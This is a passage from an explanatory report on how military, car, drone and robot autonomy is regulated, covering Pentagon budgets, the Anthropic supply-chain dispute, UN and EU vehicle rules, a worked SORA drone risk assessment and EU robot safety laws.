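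The Pentagon has requested far more money for autonomous warfare and less for operational testing. CSIS reports that the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare started with $225 million in late 2025 and that the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. The same year's request would cut the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate text would give that office the job of checking autonomous weapons. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a government audit showing that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. With many more weapons and fewer testers, either the weapons will wait longer for testing or each will get less scrutiny. Automated tests can help, but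 people still have to design them and work out what an enemy would try.

### When a supplier sets the limits

A company that supplies a weapon's software may also want to set limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

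The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

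NSPM-11 similarly instructs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). CSIS also argues that the government should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive's decision can affect a war.

The government's concern is reasonable where a supplier can change or withdraw a model during a battle, since an enemy might also gain that access by bribing an employee or breaking into the company. But a contract that forbids certain uses doesn't by itself give the supplier any technical access. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a company that risks losing its contracts has less reason to point this out. If the military runs a copy of the model on its own computers, the supplier can't interfere with it, but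 the military needs its own experts to find and fix the model's faults.

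## How do civilian regulators set the limits on autonomy?

Companies that make civilian robots choose most of the technical limits themselves, and regulators check how they chose them. The check is more thorough for some machines than for others. In much of the world, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a driverless model, and a drone operator needs permission for riskier flights. The maker of a warehouse robot can often declare for itself that the robot complies with the law.

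### Cars

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving cars at Level 3 or above. It adopted two closely matched texts because countries regulate cars differently (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for the EU, Japan and other places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises approvals from the others. The second text is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to make it law.

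Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

The maker has to show that its car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It presents a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. After sale, the maker must monitor its cars and report serious events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template set no quantitative performance requirements. For example, the template says that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but gives no maximum rate for missed pedestrians.

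The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026, sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The 2022 version lets the manufacturer set the operational design domain and the criteria for acceptable risk, provided that the overall risk is no higher than with a human driver in a comparable service.

Some details are much stricter. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre but may not drive. During a fallback stop, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless it has a severe fault, which reduces the gap the driver behind needs. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 13 metres, compared with 21 if the car in front also braked at 6.

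For security, the EU rules refer to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which has applied to new types of car in the EU since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages security, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. It must consider a long list of threats, including false satellite signals and an attack that stops the servers its cars rely on. It then assesses the risks itself and chooses "proportionate" protection. The authority tests a sample of the measures and must refuse approval if the maker ignored a listed threat.

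Engineers usually meet these duties with three voluntary standards. ISO 26262 (2018) covers faults, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers attacks, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a system that has no fault but misjudges a situation, such as a camera that mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. Regulation 155 mentions the three only in a footnote, as examples of what assessors should know.

ISO 26262 suggests fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours for its most critical functions. Under ISO/SAE 21434, which has no such figure, the company rates how feasible and harmful each attack is, then decides what risk to accept.

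The UN rules are least developed on remote support, where safety and security depend on each other most. According to a submission summarised in *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the text of Regulation 185 referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only one, remote termination, which disables the driving system. In October 2026 Britain suggested possible new requirements for what a car must do when expected remote support does not arrive (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Waymo's cars had that problem in the San Francisco blackout. The September agenda of a separate UN group on cybersecurity included proposals to amend Regulation 155 for remote operation.

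The United States has no federal rule specific to automated driving. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until the end of July 2027, and states decide who may operate on their roads. California's rules include a few firm deadlines. Since July 2026, companies have had two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area after emergency officials close it by electronic message. Officials can check compliance by timing the response. Anyone who could forge such a message could clear an area of robotaxis, so the company must also verify the sender within those two minutes.

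### China's permit freeze

China controls driverless cars largely through local permits. A company starts with road tests and moves on to "demonstration operations", in which it can charge passengers. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this stage as the last major test before full commercial service.

After the Wuhan outage, the government suspended new Level 4 licences nationwide. Bloomberg reported in April that the suspension also barred companies from expanding test projects or starting new ones, and that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. The suspension also affected Apollo Go's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, and their shares fell.

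The freeze eased in July, when the Chinese company Momenta announced that it had permission for road tests in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, presents this as part of a gradual restart. Shenzhen had recently revised its rules and sorted its roads into tiers, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Such tiers let a city set part of the operational design domain, which EU rules leave to the maker. FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go's cars returned to Wuhan in August and kept to outlying districts with simpler traffic. In October, Xpeng obtained a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, and a Volkswagen joint venture obtained one for Level 3 tests in Hefei.

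In October 2023, California suspended only Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. China's broader freeze made sense for the first few weeks, since other fleets might have had the same weakness. But without a published cause, competitors cannot check their own cars for the same fault, and outsiders cannot tell whether anything was fixed by July.

### One drone flight, step by step

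The EU lets people fly small drones without permission when the risk is low, and treats the most dangerous operations much like crewed aviation. For flights in between, operators usually apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. An international group of aviation authorities developed SORA, and the EU's aviation safety agency adopted version 2.5 in 2025.

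One example is a drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan and a top speed of 30 metres per second. It carries laboratory samples beyond its pilot's sight, 100 metres above countryside where at most 400 people live in any square kilometre. The operator goes through ten steps.

1. It describes the flight, the drone and the crew.
2. It looks up the ground risk in a table, by the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. This drone scores 5. A tenfold increase in population density adds one point.
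3. It can lower the score by reducing the harm from a crash. A well-tested parachute that makes a crash about ten times less harmful takes off one point, leaving 4.
4. It rates the chance of meeting other aircraft from a to d. Low flight in uncontrolled airspace over the countryside is rated b.
5. It can argue for a lower air risk, for instance by flying only at quiet times. This operator doesn't.
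6. It shows how the drone will avoid the aircraft it does meet. At b, it needs to detect roughly half of those that come close enough to matter.
7. It combines the two risks into a level of assurance from I to VI.
8. It considers where the drone could go if it left the planned area. In three minutes this one could fly 5.4 km. If there is a full stadium within that distance, the operator needs a more reliable way to keep the drone in or end the flight.
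9. It meets 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the control link. For the least demanding, the operator's own declaration is enough. Others need test evidence, and the most demanding need a check by an independent body.
10. It submits everything to the national aviation authority, which decides whether to allow the flight.

The seventh step uses this table.

| Final ground risk | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
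|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The sample flight needs level III, which corresponds to losing control of the drone no more than about once in 1,000 hours. Without the parachute it would need level IV, or once in 10,000 hours. By the rule of 3/*n*, an operator that relied on flight records alone would need about 3,000 hours without a loss of control for level III and 30,000 for level IV, so the parachute can save a great deal of testing. Over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, the flight would need level IV even with the parachute.

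SORA does not specify which decisions a drone may make alone, and it covers little about attackers. EU law separately requires the operator to have measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access, and the group behind SORA has written a cybersecurity extension. But the level of assurance depends on the drone, the people below and the air traffic, so the sample flight gets level III even if someone on the route wants to bring it down.

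Some of the safety measures give an attacker new options. If the crew can release the parachute by radio, an attacker may be able to choose where the drone lands. The same applies to a remote command that ends the flight when the drone leaves its area.

The United States has required pilots to keep small drones in sight unless the aviation regulator, the FAA, grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would allow flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers, though the final version may differ. The simpler of two kinds of authorisation would let a delivery company fly up to 100 drones, each weighing at most 55 pounds. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA has accepted. Operators would need a cybersecurity policy and security vetting for key staff.

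Under the proposal, drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. The usual broadcasts aren't authenticated, so an attacker could fake one and force a drone off its route. A drone with radar could check whether the aircraft was really there, but the radar would add weight and cost.

### Robots that work near people

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, gained a new edition in February 2025. It now covers security threats that could affect safety, and it includes figures for how hard a robot may hit somebody. For a brief impact on the chest, the limit is 280 newtons. Treating the chest as a spring of stiffness *k*, the highest permitted speed is

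*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*),

where μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. Suppose a 40 kg humanoid walks into somebody whose upper body counts as another 40 kg. Then μ is 20 kg, *k* is about 25,000 newtons per metre, and

*v* = 280 / √(20 × 25,000) ≈ 0.4 metres per second,

less than a third of normal walking pace. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the method was meant for robot arms and does not cover a humanoid that falls on someone.

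The standard is voluntary, but three EU laws will impose binding duties on robot makers, mostly from 2027. The dates for the AI Act reflect an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Law | Main duties for a robot's maker | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | 11 September 2026 |
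| | Design the product securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Protect safety functions against faults, mistakes and tampering | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight in high-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| | The same for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

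The Machinery Regulation has the most direct effect on how robots behave. Its section on protection against corruption requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data, and to make the machine record any interference with them. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which change what they do as they learn, must stay within their defined task and space, and people must always be able to correct them. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as detecting workers so that the robot stops, an independent body must assess it.

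The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a way for people to stop them safely, and it requires measures to make their supervisors aware of automation bias. Robot makers will have to work out which AI duties apply to them under this Act and which under the Machinery Regulation, because both laws cover AI that performs a safety function.

Humanoids count as machinery in the EU, so these general duties apply to them, but they have no detailed standard of their own. ISO 10218 was written for industrial arms, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, dates from 2014. A new standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, is being prepared. Until it is ready, the maker has to justify its method for safely stopping a machine that falls over without power. The United States has no federal standard specific to robots and relies mainly on employers' general duty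 to keep workplaces safe.

The Cyber Resilience Act should help with security flaws like those researchers found in Unitree's robots. From December 2027, companies that sell in the EU will need a process for receiving reports of flaws and must fix those flaws without delay. However, companies can assess most ordinary products themselves, so a careless one may escape notice until somebody finds a flaw.

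### When two duties conflict

Two EU laws can place competing demands on the warehouse robot's stop button. The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop to work at all times and requires makers to resist foreseeable attacks that lead to a hazardous situation. A forged stop command usually only halts the robot, while rejecting a genuine one can injure someone. This favours obeying every stop command immediately and authenticating only the restart command.

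But the Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to protect a product's essential functions against attacks that shut it down. From December 2027, a robot that any stranger can halt may breach the Act even if nobody gets hurt. Neither law specifies how many more legitimate stops may fail in exchange for fewer malicious ones. If the maker assesses its own robot, the maker's engineers decide, and a regulator may see their decision only after an accident.

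The Machinery Regulation prohibits autonomous mobile machines from operating while a required supervisory function is inactive. This function lets a person monitor the machine and stop it remotely. The rule is sensible in a warehouse, but it also lets anyone who can jam the connection stop the work.

Regulation 155 provides that its requirements "shall not restrict" those of other UN regulations, so a carmaker cannot use a slow security check as an excuse for missing the braking distance in another UN rule. The clause is less useful where no other rule sets a figure. Under the EU's 2022 rules, for example, passengers must have a way out of a stationary driverless vehicle, and a remote operator, if there is one, must be able to open its powered doors. The vehicle must also resist unauthorised access. The rules favour letting people out, but the maker decides what happens when the vehicle cannot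 verify the operator, and the approval authority can reject that decision.

For drones, it is clearer who decides. The aviation authority sees the whole application before the flight and can refuse it or add conditions. It may still miss a conflict between safety and security, because SORA does not require operators to report how their safety measures affect security.

### Outcomes or detailed requirements?

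An outcome-based rule specifies the result, such as driving at least as safely as a careful person, and lets the maker choose how to achieve and prove it. A prescriptive rule specifies a particular design, test or figure.

The best reason for outcome-based rules is that regulators cannot foresee every design. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car suppliers' association, welcomes the UN rules because they do not require a single technical solution. Some companies now use one AI model for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. A rule that required a separate component for recognising pedestrians would have excluded these cars, even if they turned out to be safer. But Japan has asked whether such cars need extra requirements, since it is hard to find out why the model made a mistake.

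Detailed rules are easier to check than general ones. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. A small company also knows what a 24-hour deadline means, but may need expensive advice to work out what counts as "proportionate" protection. China told the UN forum that its national rules would add more detailed provisions to the UN template, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

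Outcome-based rules also depend heavily on the assessor. If countries recognise each other's approvals, a maker with a weak safety case can apply to the most lenient authority. To prevent this, Regulation 155 requires authorities to share their methods before they first grant an approval, and gives other authorities 14 days to comment. That helps, but authorities also need enough experts to challenge a company that knows its own software far better than they do.

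Detailed rules can create security problems because attackers can read them too. If a rule makes every car react in the same way to the same signal, an attacker can use one trick on all of them. A fixed list of protections also goes out of date. But some basic measures, such as checking that an update comes from the manufacturer, are so well established that makers have little excuse for omitting them. Regulation 155 is a reasonable compromise because it lists known threats and protections but also requires makers to consider any other relevant risk.

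Prescriptive rules seem most useful where people have to handle an unfamiliar machine. Firefighters need every robotaxi to open in the same way, and workers need every stop button to work alike, but neither group needs to know how the software recognises a pedestrian. For driving itself, a rule on outcomes is probably better, though it would be stronger with numerical limits. SORA shows that this is possible for drones, since it sets an acceptable rate of losing control but lets the operator choose between adding a parachute and using a more reliable drone.
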